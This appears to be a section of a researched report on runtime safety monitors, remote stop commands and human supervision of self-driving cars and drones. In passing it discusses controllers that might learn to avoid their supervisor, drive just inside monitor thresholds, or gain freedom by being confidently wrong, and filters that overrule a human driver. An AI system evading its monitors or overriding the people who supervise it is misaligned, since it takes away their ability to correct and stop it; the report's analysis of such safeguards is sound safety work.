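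In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), researchers deliberately used a poorly trained driving network. Across four traffic scenarios, it averaged between 7 and 28.6 collisions with the road boundary per run without the filter, and none with it. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) tested a filter on a one-tenth-scale racing car. Without the filter, the car crashed in every run, after 36 metres on average. With it, the car completed 30 runs of 25 seconds without a crash. That result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%, and every run began inside the region the researchers had verified as safe.

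*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) reports a test in which a driver tried to race a full-size vehicle around an oval track while a filter checked the driver's inputs. The filter slowed the vehicle before bends and kept it on the track when the driver steered too little. When the researchers later simulated the same inputs without the filter, the simulated vehicle left the track.

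That filter overruled a person, which conflicts with the aim of human override. UN Regulation No. 157 provides a precedent by letting a car suppress driver input that is about to cause a collision. But a filter that reduces steering also needs an accurate map of where the car may go. If a police officer told a driver to cross a kerb to let an ambulance past, a filter that treated the kerb as a wall would hinder the driver.

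### Monitors for end-to-end driving

Cars that use a single network from camera to steering are harder to monitor than cars built from separate modules. In a modular car, a monitor can compare a list of detected vehicles with the planned path, but an end-to-end network may have no such list. *Argus* (2025) describes a related limitation of earlier monitors, some of which work only with Apollo, Baidu's modular system. It proposes a general framework that watches for hazards continuously, responds to them and then returns the car to normal driving, instead of only parking it.

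In some new systems, the network also generates a short explanation of its next action. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a monitor that compares this explanation with the planned path. If the explanation is "yield to the cyclist" but the path does not slow down, the mismatch indicates a fault. The monitor cannot catch an error that appears in both the explanation and the path. For example, a network that has not detected the cyclist may generate an explanation that the road is clear and then drive accordingly.

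*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a runtime that checks the network's proposed paths and, if it rejects them all, looks for a recovery path that passes the same kind of check. The runtime keeps watching for new hazards while the car follows the recovery path. If no path passes, the car brakes conservatively. This is probably the best remaining choice, but braking lacks the assurance of a checked path, so the car relies on its least certain manoeuvre in the most difficult situations.

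*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) moves the check to the level of the route. Its monitor rejects commands that would take the vehicle into a restricted area or make it impossible to finish the trip within its remaining budget. Such a monitor could help a fleet obey an emergency geofencing message, because it would block a forbidden turn even if the driving network's training had included no such messages.

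### Trustworthy sensing and somewhere to go

A monitor can act only on what its sensors detect. If it takes its list of objects from the learned controller's perception software, it will miss any pedestrian that the software misses. A separate radar or lidar reduces this danger, but fog or heavy rain can affect several sensors at once, and a simple sensor may not distinguish a plastic bag from a rock.

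A monitor also cannot do better than its backup manoeuvre, and braking in a tunnel or hovering on an empty battery is a poor one. Having several backups helps. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) describes a filter that simulates several backups in parallel and uses one that remains safe over the next few moments. Its developers tried it on a small rover among pedestrians and on a quadrotor among virtual obstacles. The safety proof still assumes that engineers have certified the backups.

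The monitor also needs a built-in assumption about how badly other people might behave. A car at 15 m/s needs about 3.5 seconds to stop in the earlier example, and a pedestrian can walk 5 metres in that time. A monitor built for the worst case would brake for everyone within 5 metres of the car's path, which on a city street means nearly everyone on the pavement. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a monitor based on a similar principle, which switches to the backup if the region the car could reach overlaps an obstacle or the region another vehicle could reach. For city traffic, engineers have to assume that pedestrians mostly stay on the pavement, so the guarantee holds only while they do.

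Even rare false alarms add up across a fleet. A monitor that checked ten times a second and wrongly stopped the car once in a million checks would cause a needless stop about every 28 hours of driving. With 4,000 cars each driving ten hours a day, that would be 1,440 needless stops a day, some of them in front of other traffic.

*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) proposes making the filter less cautious when the driving network is confident. In preliminary tests with one-tenth-scale cars, this filter matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed filter in familiar conditions and the safety of the strictest one in unfamiliar conditions. But the network then influences its own supervision and gets more freedom when it is confidently wrong, a weakness the design shares with the off-switch game.

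### What holds for an arbitrary controller

The strongest argument for runtime assurance is that its central guarantee requires no trust in the learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues state that a properly assured mechanism keeps the system safe for all time, whatever the primary controller is. The reasoning is short:

1. The machine starts in the safe set, so the backup could keep it out of trouble.
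2. At each check, the monitor lets the controller continue only if the machine will still be in the safe set at the next check, whatever the controller does in between.
3. Otherwise the backup takes over, and it keeps the machine in the safe set.

The machine therefore never leaves the safe set, whether the controller is a good network, a random-number generator or a network that has learned to avoid its supervisor.

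Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove safety without verifying even the backup controller in advance. They rely on checks during operation instead. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlling groups of simulated F-16s sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the aircraft did not collide.

The guarantee covers only the limits that engineers wrote down, and it assumes that the sensors, brakes and model of the car are accurate enough. It does not ensure that the car makes progress, since a bad controller could trigger the backup at every junction. A controller could still drive constantly just inside the threshold, or favour streets where stopping is legal but inconvenient for everyone else.

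A monitor designed to prevent collisions also does not automatically enforce a person's stop command. If the road is clear, it will let a car drive past an officer's raised hand. Engineers have to make the command a separate trigger for the backup. Obedience then no longer depends on how past interruptions shaped the learned controller, which removes most of the difficulty with safe interruptibility for that command. The officer's hand signal is an exception if only the learned network can recognise it, because the command still passes through the component that the monitor was supposed to control.

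### Keeping the stop path separate

The stop command should share as little as possible with the controller it stops. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes an arrangement for flight-testing a neural-network controller. The network's commands go through a safety filter, while a human safety pilot's commands take a parallel route that bypasses the network and the filter. A selector passes either the filtered commands or the pilot's to the aircraft. The pilot can take control even if the network and filter both fail, but not if the selector is stuck.

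Shared power and computing are easy to overlook. Suppose a driving computer fails once in 1,000 hours and its monitor is out of action 0.1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both are out of action about once in a million hours. If 1% of the driving computer's failures come from a power supply that also feeds the monitor, the rate rises to about eleven in a million hours. Making the monitor more reliable would hardly help, because the power supply causes most of the joint failures.

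A common precaution is a heartbeat, a regular signal that shows a component is still running. If the signal stops, the backup takes over without waiting for a command. The NASA drone treated ten seconds without a heartbeat as an autopilot failure. A car would need a much shorter limit, because at 15 m/s it would cover 150 metres in that time.

### The Norwegian bus test

A monitor can also limit the damage from false steering commands, as long as the attacker cannot reach the monitor. It does not protect against a false stop command, because its own backup response is also to stop. If a company can remotely halt its fleet in an emergency, an intruder could use the same command when nothing is wrong, and an employee could send it by selecting the wrong menu item.

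In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo area, tested how much access manufacturers had to their electric buses. It took a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL into a chamber inside a mountain to examine their communications in isolation. The test took place on 14 August, according to a photo caption in Newsday. Both were ordinary buses with human drivers.

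Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could access the control system for the battery and power supply over the mobile network, for software updates and diagnostics. In theory, the manufacturer could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable. An AP report in Fortune (2025) said more bluntly that the test showed the manufacturer could remotely turn the buses off. Ruter did not claim that Yutong had ever used this capability. The cameras on the buses had no internet connection.

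The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air, so it could not be accessed this way. But electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) points out that its software also cannot be fixed wirelessly. That limitation may be acceptable for a bus with a driver. A robotaxi company would struggle without remote updates. Waymo, for example, needed one to correct how its cars responded to police hand signals.

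Ruter found that the Yutong bus had only one connection between its critical functions and the outside world, which made the bus easy to isolate. Ruter began introducing a way to delay incoming signals so that its staff could inspect updates first, and it is developing firewalls that keep control local. It promised stricter requirements for future purchases. Experts separately found weaknesses in an update platform that Yutong used, and the provider has since dealt with them.

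Ruter wants to act before the next generation of buses becomes more integrated and harder to secure. That concern seems justified because a self-driving bus needs far more connections between its computers and its brakes. Delaying incoming signals would also be harder, since it could hold up a genuine emergency stop as well as a suspicious update.

### UN Regulations 155 and 156

Two UN regulations cover the security of these connections in countries that use type approval. Both entered into force in January 2021, and the EU has applied them to all new cars, buses and lorries since July 2024. They do not cover drones, and the United States does not apply them.

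Regulation No. 155, on cybersecurity, requires the manufacturer to have an audited management system for finding and reducing risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must assess the threats, add proportionate protections and test them. It must also monitor for attacks after sale and report to the approval authority at least once a year. An annex lists threats including false messages to the vehicle and misuse of the manufacturer's servers by its own staff.

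Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to protect software updates against tampering, record which software each vehicle type uses, and assess whether an update affects the vehicle's approval. If an update fails halfway, the vehicle must be able to restore the earlier version or enter a safe state.

These rules would make it harder for an outsider to send a false stop command. They do much less about the situation that worried Ruter, because they make the manufacturer responsible for security and treat its access to the vehicle as legitimate. A manufacturer could still disable a bus that satisfies both regulations. Regulation No. 155 also does not limit how many vehicles one command may stop, so an operator that wants a limit has to put it in the purchase contract or build it itself.

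### Limiting what one command can do

The basic defence is authentication: the vehicle checks a digital signature to confirm that a command came from an authorised sender. The signed message should also contain a time or serial number, so that a recorded command cannot be reused. Authentication does not help if an authorised employee makes a mistake or someone steals an employee's credentials, so an operator needs other limits.

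A rate limit on remote stops gives staff time to catch a mistaken order. If a 4,000-car fleet accepted at most 50 stops a minute, a mistake caught after five minutes would strand 250 cars instead of all of them. But stopping the whole fleet on purpose would take 80 minutes, which is far too long if a software update has caused the cars to run red lights. The operator could allow staff to exceed the limit with a second person's approval, which would have to come quickly enough to meet California's two-minute deadline for geofencing orders.

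An area limit works similarly. A dispatcher dealing with a fire could have authority to stop or divert cars within a kilometre of it, but not across the city. This would contain most mistakes without delaying a local emergency response.

Local confirmation means that something on the vehicle, or someone in it, checks a command before it takes effect. This check can help choose where to stop, since a car can detect that it is on a railway crossing and clear the tracks first. Letting the check decide whether to stop is dangerous, because the car's faulty judgment may be why someone sent the command. German law sensibly lets a vehicle refuse a manoeuvre requested by its supervisor, but not a deactivation.

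Each of these checks can also block a genuine command. If a company's signing keys expire or its servers fail, a car that requires a valid signature will reject its operator's commands. A physical stop control on the vehicle would still work, as long as it did not depend on the network or the driving computer. A vandal could also press it, but would stop only one car at a time.

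## Experiments on people who take over or supervise vehicles

A working stop control helps only if someone uses it in time. Researchers have measured how people respond in driving simulators, in mock control rooms and at remote steering wheels.

### How long a takeover takes

In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a simulated self-driving car and reads or plays with a phone. An alarm sounds, often because a crashed vehicle blocks the lane, and the researchers record how long the volunteer takes to brake or steer. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h covers 98 metres. Averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

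The table gives results from studies that compared two conditions directly.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Watching or reading something hands-free | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
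| Sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 s |

The figures for handheld devices, hands-free visual tasks and second takeovers are the most reliable, because each of the others comes from five or fewer studies. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

People take over faster when the situation is urgent. Takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds when a collision was imminent and 3.95 seconds when there was no foreseeable danger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people with time to spare use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so a long takeover time is not always a bad sign.

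The effect of practice is more worrying for real cars. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several test conditions, and many of them therefore knew that another alarm was coming. A driver who has not had a takeover alarm in three months is more like a first-time participant, and may well respond even more slowly.

The averages also leave out people who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn that crash risk depends on the slowest drivers, such as those who have fallen asleep, and that their results cannot show how much time is safe. Only five of the studies used a real car.

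### Touching the controls and controlling the car

Researchers disagree about when a takeover ends. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found two common definitions. Some researchers say the takeover ends when the driver's hands return to the wheel, while others say it ends at the first deliberate input, usually a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way.

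Drivers put their hands back on the wheel partly by reflex, and this takes about as long in a simple situation as in a complicated one. To steer or brake deliberately, they must first understand the traffic, and they may still do the wrong thing. Takeover time doesn't measure whether the response was safe, so a driver who swerves into an occupied lane after one second still records a short time. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which people with little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously.

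Recordings from real roads also show a gap between taking control and restoring safety. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems and examined 6,206 of them in detail. They measured safety by time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. A car 30 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 m/s has a time to collision of 3 seconds.

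In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision came in the five seconds after the switch-off, not the five before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds after they had control.

This shows that danger often peaks after the handover, but not that the takeovers made matters worse, because the vehicle ahead may have been braking and nobody knows what the system would have done. The drivers were probably better prepared than most would be at Level 3. At Level 2 they had to watch the road, and in 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering they had begun to act before the system switched off. All the recordings came from cars running software based on openpilot, an open-source driving system, so many of the drivers may have been enthusiasts.

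Takeover times in real cars can also be shorter than in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. Those drivers were probably professional testers who expected trouble.

The 10-second minimum in UN Regulation No. 157 is enough for most people who have been reading. In an experiment by Li and others, included in a review by Liang and colleagues, young readers took an average of 3.6 seconds in a non-urgent situation and older readers took 4.3 seconds. The older group's times had a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If those times followed a log-normal curve, a skewed shape that often fits reaction times, about one older reader in 80 would need more than 10 seconds and would have to rely on the automatic stop.

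Liang and colleagues conclude that giving drivers more time than they need to take over improves results up to a point, but too much time makes them worse, partly because a very early request can seem like a false alarm. They propose a variable allowance equal to the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer. Longer warnings also require the car to detect problems earlier. At 130 km/h, a 12-second warning requires it to know about an obstacle 433 metres ahead.

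### Driving a car from a distance

A remote driver sees the road slightly late, and there is a further delay before the car receives each command. At 10 mph (4.5 m/s), a total delay of 250 milliseconds adds about 1.1 metres to the distance the car travels before it responds. At 65 mph (29.1 m/s), it adds 7.3 metres. The table also includes an assumed human reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s².

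| Distance travelled | At 10 mph | At 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| During the 250 ms delay | 1.1 m | 7.3 m |
| During the human reaction | 6.7 m | 43.6 m |
| While braking | 2.0 m | 84.4 m |
| Total | 9.8 m | 135.3 m |

In a single emergency stop, the delay therefore matters less than the person's reaction time. It affects steering more because steering requires constant small corrections. A remote driver who sees the car drifting left turns the wheel right, sees no change yet, and turns it further. By the time the video shows the effect, the car is heading too far right. At higher speeds, the car also travels further between corrections.

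*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) describes a test in which the car took up to 750 milliseconds to follow a steering command. At 20 km/h, it would travel 4.2 metres in that time. The researchers considered their system safe only below that speed, and they based this judgment on about 250 seconds of recorded driving. Much of the lag came from the car's own steering system, and a faster network would not have removed that part.

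*A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) reports a lane-keeping test that measured how far the wheels were from the lane borders after the vehicle stopped. Without assistance, the operator strayed out of the lane as delay and speed increased. With software that turned the operator's commands into a planned path, the errors still grew but stayed much smaller. The results are good evidence that delay harms steering, but we can infer little from them about city speeds, because they are averages of only three trials and the vehicle moved at about 1 m/s, slower than walking pace, in one of the track tests.

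A steady delay is easier to handle than a changing one, according to earlier work reviewed in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026). A driver can learn to turn slightly early if the delay is always 150 milliseconds, but not if it jumps between 50 and 400. Engineers can keep the delay constant by holding back video frames that arrive early, but this makes the average delay longer.

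These tests provide less evidence about video quality, but part of its effect can be calculated from geometry. At 65 mph, a car moves about 1 metre between frames at 30 frames a second, and 2.9 metres at 10. Resolution limits how far ahead the operator can recognise objects. If a camera 1,280 pixels wide covers a 90-degree view, a pedestrian half a metre wide and 50 metres away takes up fewer than ten pixels, before compression blurs the image.

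Remote drivers also can't feel the car brake or pull sideways in a bend, or hear the road. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), drawing partly on research on ships, lists missing physical sensation and sound among the main human problems of remote operation. A driver in the car can feel that they are braking too hard before looking at the speedometer, whereas a remote driver has to judge this from the picture. This probably contributes to harsh braking, but measuring how much would take a small experiment that adds motion to the operator's seat and changes nothing else.

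*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analyses 183 cases on city streets in Las Vegas in which a safety driver in the car had to intervene because of the remote driver's performance. An empty robotaxi would have nobody on board to correct such mistakes. The 183 cases are a count rather than a rate, so they do not show whether remote driving was more dangerous than ordinary driving. Remote drivers braked, accelerated and steered less harshly as they gained experience, which suggests that practice helps.

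### Calculating how many machines one person can serve

Remote supervision saves money only if one person can look after several machines. The usual estimate, called fan-out, uses two quantities:

- **Neglect time (NT)** is how long a machine can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level.
- **Interaction time (IT)** is how long the operator then needs to deal with it, including the time to understand its situation.

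Each machine goes through a cycle of length NT + IT and occupies the operator for IT of it. The number of machines that fit into one cycle is therefore

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

If a car can drive alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can serve ten cars. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) attributes this calculation to Olsen and Goodrich and reports that operators in earlier work could command 8 to 12 robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in a simulated search task, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. The paper says this number is likely to depend heavily on the task.

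It may also depend on trust. *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023) describes a version of the calculation that includes indirect interaction time, which varies with the operator's trust in the robot. An operator who distrusts a robot may keep checking on it when it doesn't need attention.

Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, worked out the fan-out for drones inspecting buildings. They estimated these demands per drone from three trial participants and the design of their simulation:

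1. A launch after charging took 5 seconds and came up about every 526 seconds.
2. A new route took 51 seconds, and a manual rescue took 38. Each came up 0.4 times in seven minutes.
3. Together, these meant one interaction every 263 seconds, lasting 24.8 seconds on average.
4. Dividing 263 by 24.8 gives a fan-out of 10.6, or about ten drones.

At the full fan-out, the operator would be busy every second and requests would have to arrive without overlapping, but in practice they arrive at random. With Xu and colleagues' figures, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 11 seconds with 5 drones, 40 seconds with 10 and 104 seconds with 15. A 40-second wait is usually acceptable for a hovering drone but not for one drifting towards a wall.

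*Reverse to Advance* (2026) makes a similar point about laboratory robots. Ten robots would occupy one operator for only 9% to 31% of the time on average, depending on the task, but that average does not limit how many robots could need help at once or how long they would wait.

Fleet operators can use the same kind of calculation. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) divides the rate at which cars call for help by the rate at which one operator can answer. If 1,000 cars each called once an hour and each call took two minutes, 34 operators could just keep up, though queues would be long at busy moments. If a power cut made all 1,000 cars call at once, the same 34 operators would need about an hour to answer them all.

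### What supervisors miss as fleets grow

Xu and colleagues tested their estimate on six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed. Each pilot supervised simulated fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for seven minutes each. A mixed-reality headset showed the drones moving through a miniature city. The researchers stopped each session three times, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had halted and why. A score of 1 meant perfect awareness.

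| Drones | Awareness of drone status and safety | Workload (1 to 10) | Inspection points covered per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 4.2 | 39.6 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 5.8 | 38.2 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 6.3 | 32.1 |

Moving from 5 drones to 10 nearly doubled the work done, as expected from the fan-out, but cut safety awareness by about a quarter. A company that chose its fleet size by output would probably not notice this loss until something went wrong. Output per drone fell at 15 drones, perhaps partly because they had covered about 90% of the points and had little work left.

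With only six pilots, the difference between 0.63 and 0.61 is too small to be meaningful, but the pilots' accounts are consistent with the larger drop. They said they planned routes with 5 drones but mostly reacted to alerts with 15. One professional said of the largest fleet, "15 I only do in a simulator", and most considered 5 realistic for real flights.

For cars, the closest study is Bogg and Birrell's *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025). Twenty-four people watched 3, 5, 7 and 9 simulated cars in a suburb modelled on Coventry, England, for 15 minutes each. They only had to notice which cars needed help and pass them to another operator. Awareness was highest with five cars, and monitoring was best with five to seven. With three, people tended to micromanage and send help to cars that did not need it.

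According to the paper's abstract, people could handle short surges to nine cars without a significant loss of performance, but according to Coventry University's account of the same experiment, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), performance dropped considerably. Both accounts support a limit of about five to seven cars for continuous monitoring.

The university also reports an average response time of 13 seconds. A car at 15 m/s would cover 195 metres in that time, so the delay is acceptable only if the car has already stopped.

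Larger numbers are possible when the machines need less attention. *GURU* (2026) reports that one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds in field studies by DARPA, the US military's research agency, but that the measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. According to Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems*, a NASA-sponsored working group found that the need to communicate affected workload more than the number of drones did. Its lead scientist, Samantha Emerson, told DroneLife (2026) that safe limits also depend on nearby air traffic and the size of the area being watched. These findings are a further reason to doubt fixed ratios such as China's one safety officer for three taxis.

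### When supervisors follow the car's judgment

Supervisors may mostly repeat the vehicle's own assessment. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) analysed how the same 24 people decided whether to intervene. Each car displayed a message about why it had stopped. People sent help 92% of the time when the message included a request for it, and left the car alone 94% of the time when it did not.

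Some of this is good judgment, since most of the cars that sent no message were fine. But people who rely on the message add little protection when a car fails to detect its own problem.

The researchers also tested an amber border that appeared when a car had been stationary for 10 seconds. People intervened more often without the border, both when a car seemed to need help and when it did not, although the researchers had expected them to miss more problems. This is probably because participants had learned that amber usually meant a temporary stop, so the border reassured them, sometimes wrongly. The researchers removed the border only from the last event for one car in each trial, so fatigue or impatience may also have affected the result.

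People were also more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still. More than half of the needless interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, and participants suggested adding a camera inside the car. A camera could prevent many of these errors without reducing the number of cars each person supervises.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, found that touch signals, with or without visual ones, improved awareness of hazards to cars and drones without increasing workload. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes operators who had to compare a drone's health readings with the manufacturer's checklist during the flight, relying heavily on memory. Software can make that comparison and show the operator only the faults.

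### Long shifts in which nothing happens

Too little work may be as harmful as too much. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* argues from theory, without measuring operators, that a remote operator who receives very few requests in a shift may become less vigilant. *Adaptive automation* cites earlier research on automation to link low workload to possible fatigue and loss of vigilance.

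Evidence from drivers is mixed. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, a study on real roads, found that how much automation seemed to tire drivers depended on what it was compared with. When measured against a strict control condition, automation may cause less fatigue than videos of people asleep at the wheel suggest, because some of those people might have fallen asleep in an ordinary car too. The study also describes drivers' use of phones and other distractions as a significant safety concern.

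Short experiments cannot show whether supervisors would catch rare problems. Bogg and Birrell's 24 participants spent a total of 24 hours supervising cars, and the six FleetScape pilots spent about two hours supervising drones. In the car experiment, each vehicle presented a possible reason to intervene about every ten minutes, so someone watching seven cars saw about 42 an hour. If a real robotaxi had a serious problem that it failed to report once in every 1,000 hours, someone supervising seven would encounter one about every 18 eight-hour shifts, or roughly once a month. A supervisor who catches nearly all of 42 problems an hour might easily miss one that rare.

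### Two views of the human backup

One view of these experiments is that people are a poor final safeguard. They need seconds to take over and longer to regain control, they lose track of individual machines as fleets grow, and they tend to accept what a car reports about its condition. The Waymo taxi that rolled forward after it stopped detecting a police officer did not identify this as a mistake, so nothing triggered a request for help. To stop it, a remote supervisor would have had to be watching that car at that moment and react almost at once.

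The other view is that people do well when the system gives them a suitable task. Drivers respond sooner to sound or vibration than to a light, and supervisors almost always help when a car sends a clear request. German law already builds on this by requiring a car to reach a minimal risk condition before it requests its supervisor's approval for an unusual manoeuvre. If the supervisor then takes 13 seconds to respond, the car blocks the road for 13 seconds. *Adaptive automation* applies a similar idea inside the car, and its participants reported the lowest workload when automatic steering acted as a backup while they were distracted, instead of driving until it forced them to take over.

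The evidence better supports the second view for problems that a vehicle can detect early, and the first view for sudden dangers and errors that the vehicle does not recognise. Nobody yet knows whether good design keeps supervisors alert for months. A fleet operator could find out by occasionally inserting simulated faults into supervisors' normal work, including some that the car does not report, and recording how many they catch. If supervisors caught 95% in their first week and 70% after six months, the operator would know that its human oversight was getting worse.

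## What operating fleets report about human intervention

The records that companies send to regulators might show whether supervisors of real fleets are missing problems or falling behind. For years, the main public record of this kind was California's annual disengagement report.

### What counted as a disengagement

Companies that tested self-driving cars in California had to report how many miles the cars drove and how often a person took over. The DMV's definition of a takeover, quoted in *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018*, covered failures of the technology and situations where the safe operation of the car required the driver to take control.

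The second case depends on judgment, so companies could report different figures for the same driving and defend each one. Suppose a test driver takes over ten times in a day: once because the software crashes, three times because she doubts that the car will yield to a cyclist, and six times because she would rather drive past a school herself. One company might report all ten takeovers, and another might leave out the school and report four. A third might also replay the encounters with cyclists in a simulator, find that the car would have yielded, and report only the software crash.

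The figures also depended on where the cars drove, since driving through an empty suburb tests a car less than driving the same distance in a city centre. A company could improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would have made the testing more dangerous.

Markey (2026), the senator's letter to the companies about their remote staff, cites an anonymous former remote operator at Waymo who reportedly said in 2021 that he had to disengage the system and intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements in all of 2020, over more than 600,000 miles. Markey calls the reason for the discrepancy unclear. The operator and the company may have counted different things.

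Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, pointed out that Nuro, which is working with Uber on a robotaxi service, averaged 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 the year before. The software may have become worse, but Nuro may also have moved to harder streets or told its drivers to be more careful. The figure alone doesn't show which of these explains the drop.

The final report of this kind probably came out in February 2026. It covered more than 9 million miles driven under testing permits between December 2024 and November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). It therefore provides little information about commercial taxi rides with no one in the driver's seat.

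### Why California dropped the reports

By 2020 disengagement reports were unpopular, as the title of Hawkins's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports* suggests. The California DMV had at first planned to expand them. Companies collectively opposed this, arguing that many disengagements are routine or precautionary, so other measures are more closely related to safety. The DMV agreed and removed the requirement from its April 2026 regulations, saying that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

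The companies had an interest in dropping a number that others used against them, but they were right that it could not be used to rank companies. Their argument is weaker when the number is used to track a single company over time. If Nuro kept the same counting rules and similar routes, a threefold rise in its disengagement rate would at least justify a question from the regulator.

### What companies report now

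Three kinds of event replace disengagements.

| Event | What counts | What the report includes |
|---|---|---|
| System failure, with a test driver on board | A malfunction or degradation keeps the ADS from reliably doing its part of the driving, and the driver takes over because of it | Time, place and cause, in plain language |
| Immobilization, with no driver on board | The car cannot go on until a person drives it, or until a remote driver helps if it has no manual controls | Time, place, vehicle and speed limit, among other things |
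| Hard braking | The car loses at least 3 m/s while braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Time, place, vehicle, the object that triggered the braking, its distance and closing speed |

The braking threshold is the most objective of the three because software can apply it without human judgment, but it misses some events. Companies do not have to report a car that brakes hard for no reason on a street with a 25 mph limit, or one that stops needlessly at 4 m/s², the deceleration rate in the UN rules for an automatic fallback.

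The definition used for the system-failure report still leaves room for interpretation. If every component works as designed but the car is about to pull out in front of a cyclist, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The list of causes includes the actions of other road users, so the DMV may expect companies to report such cases.

None of the three reports counts ordinary remote assistance. If a driverless car stops in a lane for four minutes, receives a suggested path from an assistant and drives on, no human driver has moved it, so the stop does not appear to meet the definition of an immobilization. California's previous measure was a poor guide to how often people intervene, and the new measures, though better, track something else.

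Companies had 120 days from 28 April 2026 to set up the new reports, so the reports were due to start in late August. Companies must file them monthly or quarterly, depending on the permit, according to a California DMV memo (2026). The DMV does not seem to have published any results yet.

California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, also collects quarterly filings. Platform Aeronaut's *Reported vehicle IDs*, an independent tracker, warns that the public versions may leave out vehicle numbers, trip details or whole tables while the commission considers companies' confidentiality claims.

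### What seven companies disclosed about remote staff

In February 2026, Senator Markey wrote to ask for the missing figures, including the number of remote sessions per mile or per trip and the share of sessions that changed what the car did. On 31 March he published the replies with his findings, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

Waymo reported having about 3,000 vehicles and about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, figures that also appear in its *Advice, not control* (2026). About half of the assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The 70 include a specialist team that handles collisions and calls from police and works only in the United States.

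This comes to about 43 vehicles per assistant, or fourteen times as many as China's guidelines allow for each remote safety officer. In the experiments on supervision, people could watch only five to seven cars well. Waymo's ratio is possible because its assistants wait in a pool and answer one request at a time instead of watching cars.

The seven companies' staff differ in where they work, how quickly the signal reaches them and whether they can drive. The delays in the table are one-way averages unless marked otherwise.

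| Company | Location of staff | Delay | Can staff drive the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | US and Philippines | 150 ms (US) and 250 ms (abroad), both medians | No, but some can prompt a stopped car to creep at 2 mph |
| Tesla | US | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Zoox | US | 333 ms at worst | No |
| May Mobility | US | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | US | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | No |
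| Nuro | US | 200 ms | No |
| Aurora (lorries) | US | Not given | No |

Markey's office argues that Waymo's own figures undermine the company's claim that distance matters less than network quality. The extra 100 milliseconds of delay are real, but a car at 15 m/s covers only 1.5 metres in that time, and many cars that need advice have already stopped. His office also concedes that no research has established what delay makes remote assistance dangerous, and the 300-millisecond figure it cites comes from work on remote driving.

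How long a car waits for a person to answer its request matters much more. Markey asked for the average and worst-case times, and Waymo replied only that the average is "a matter of seconds". A wait of seconds matters little if the car has already stopped.

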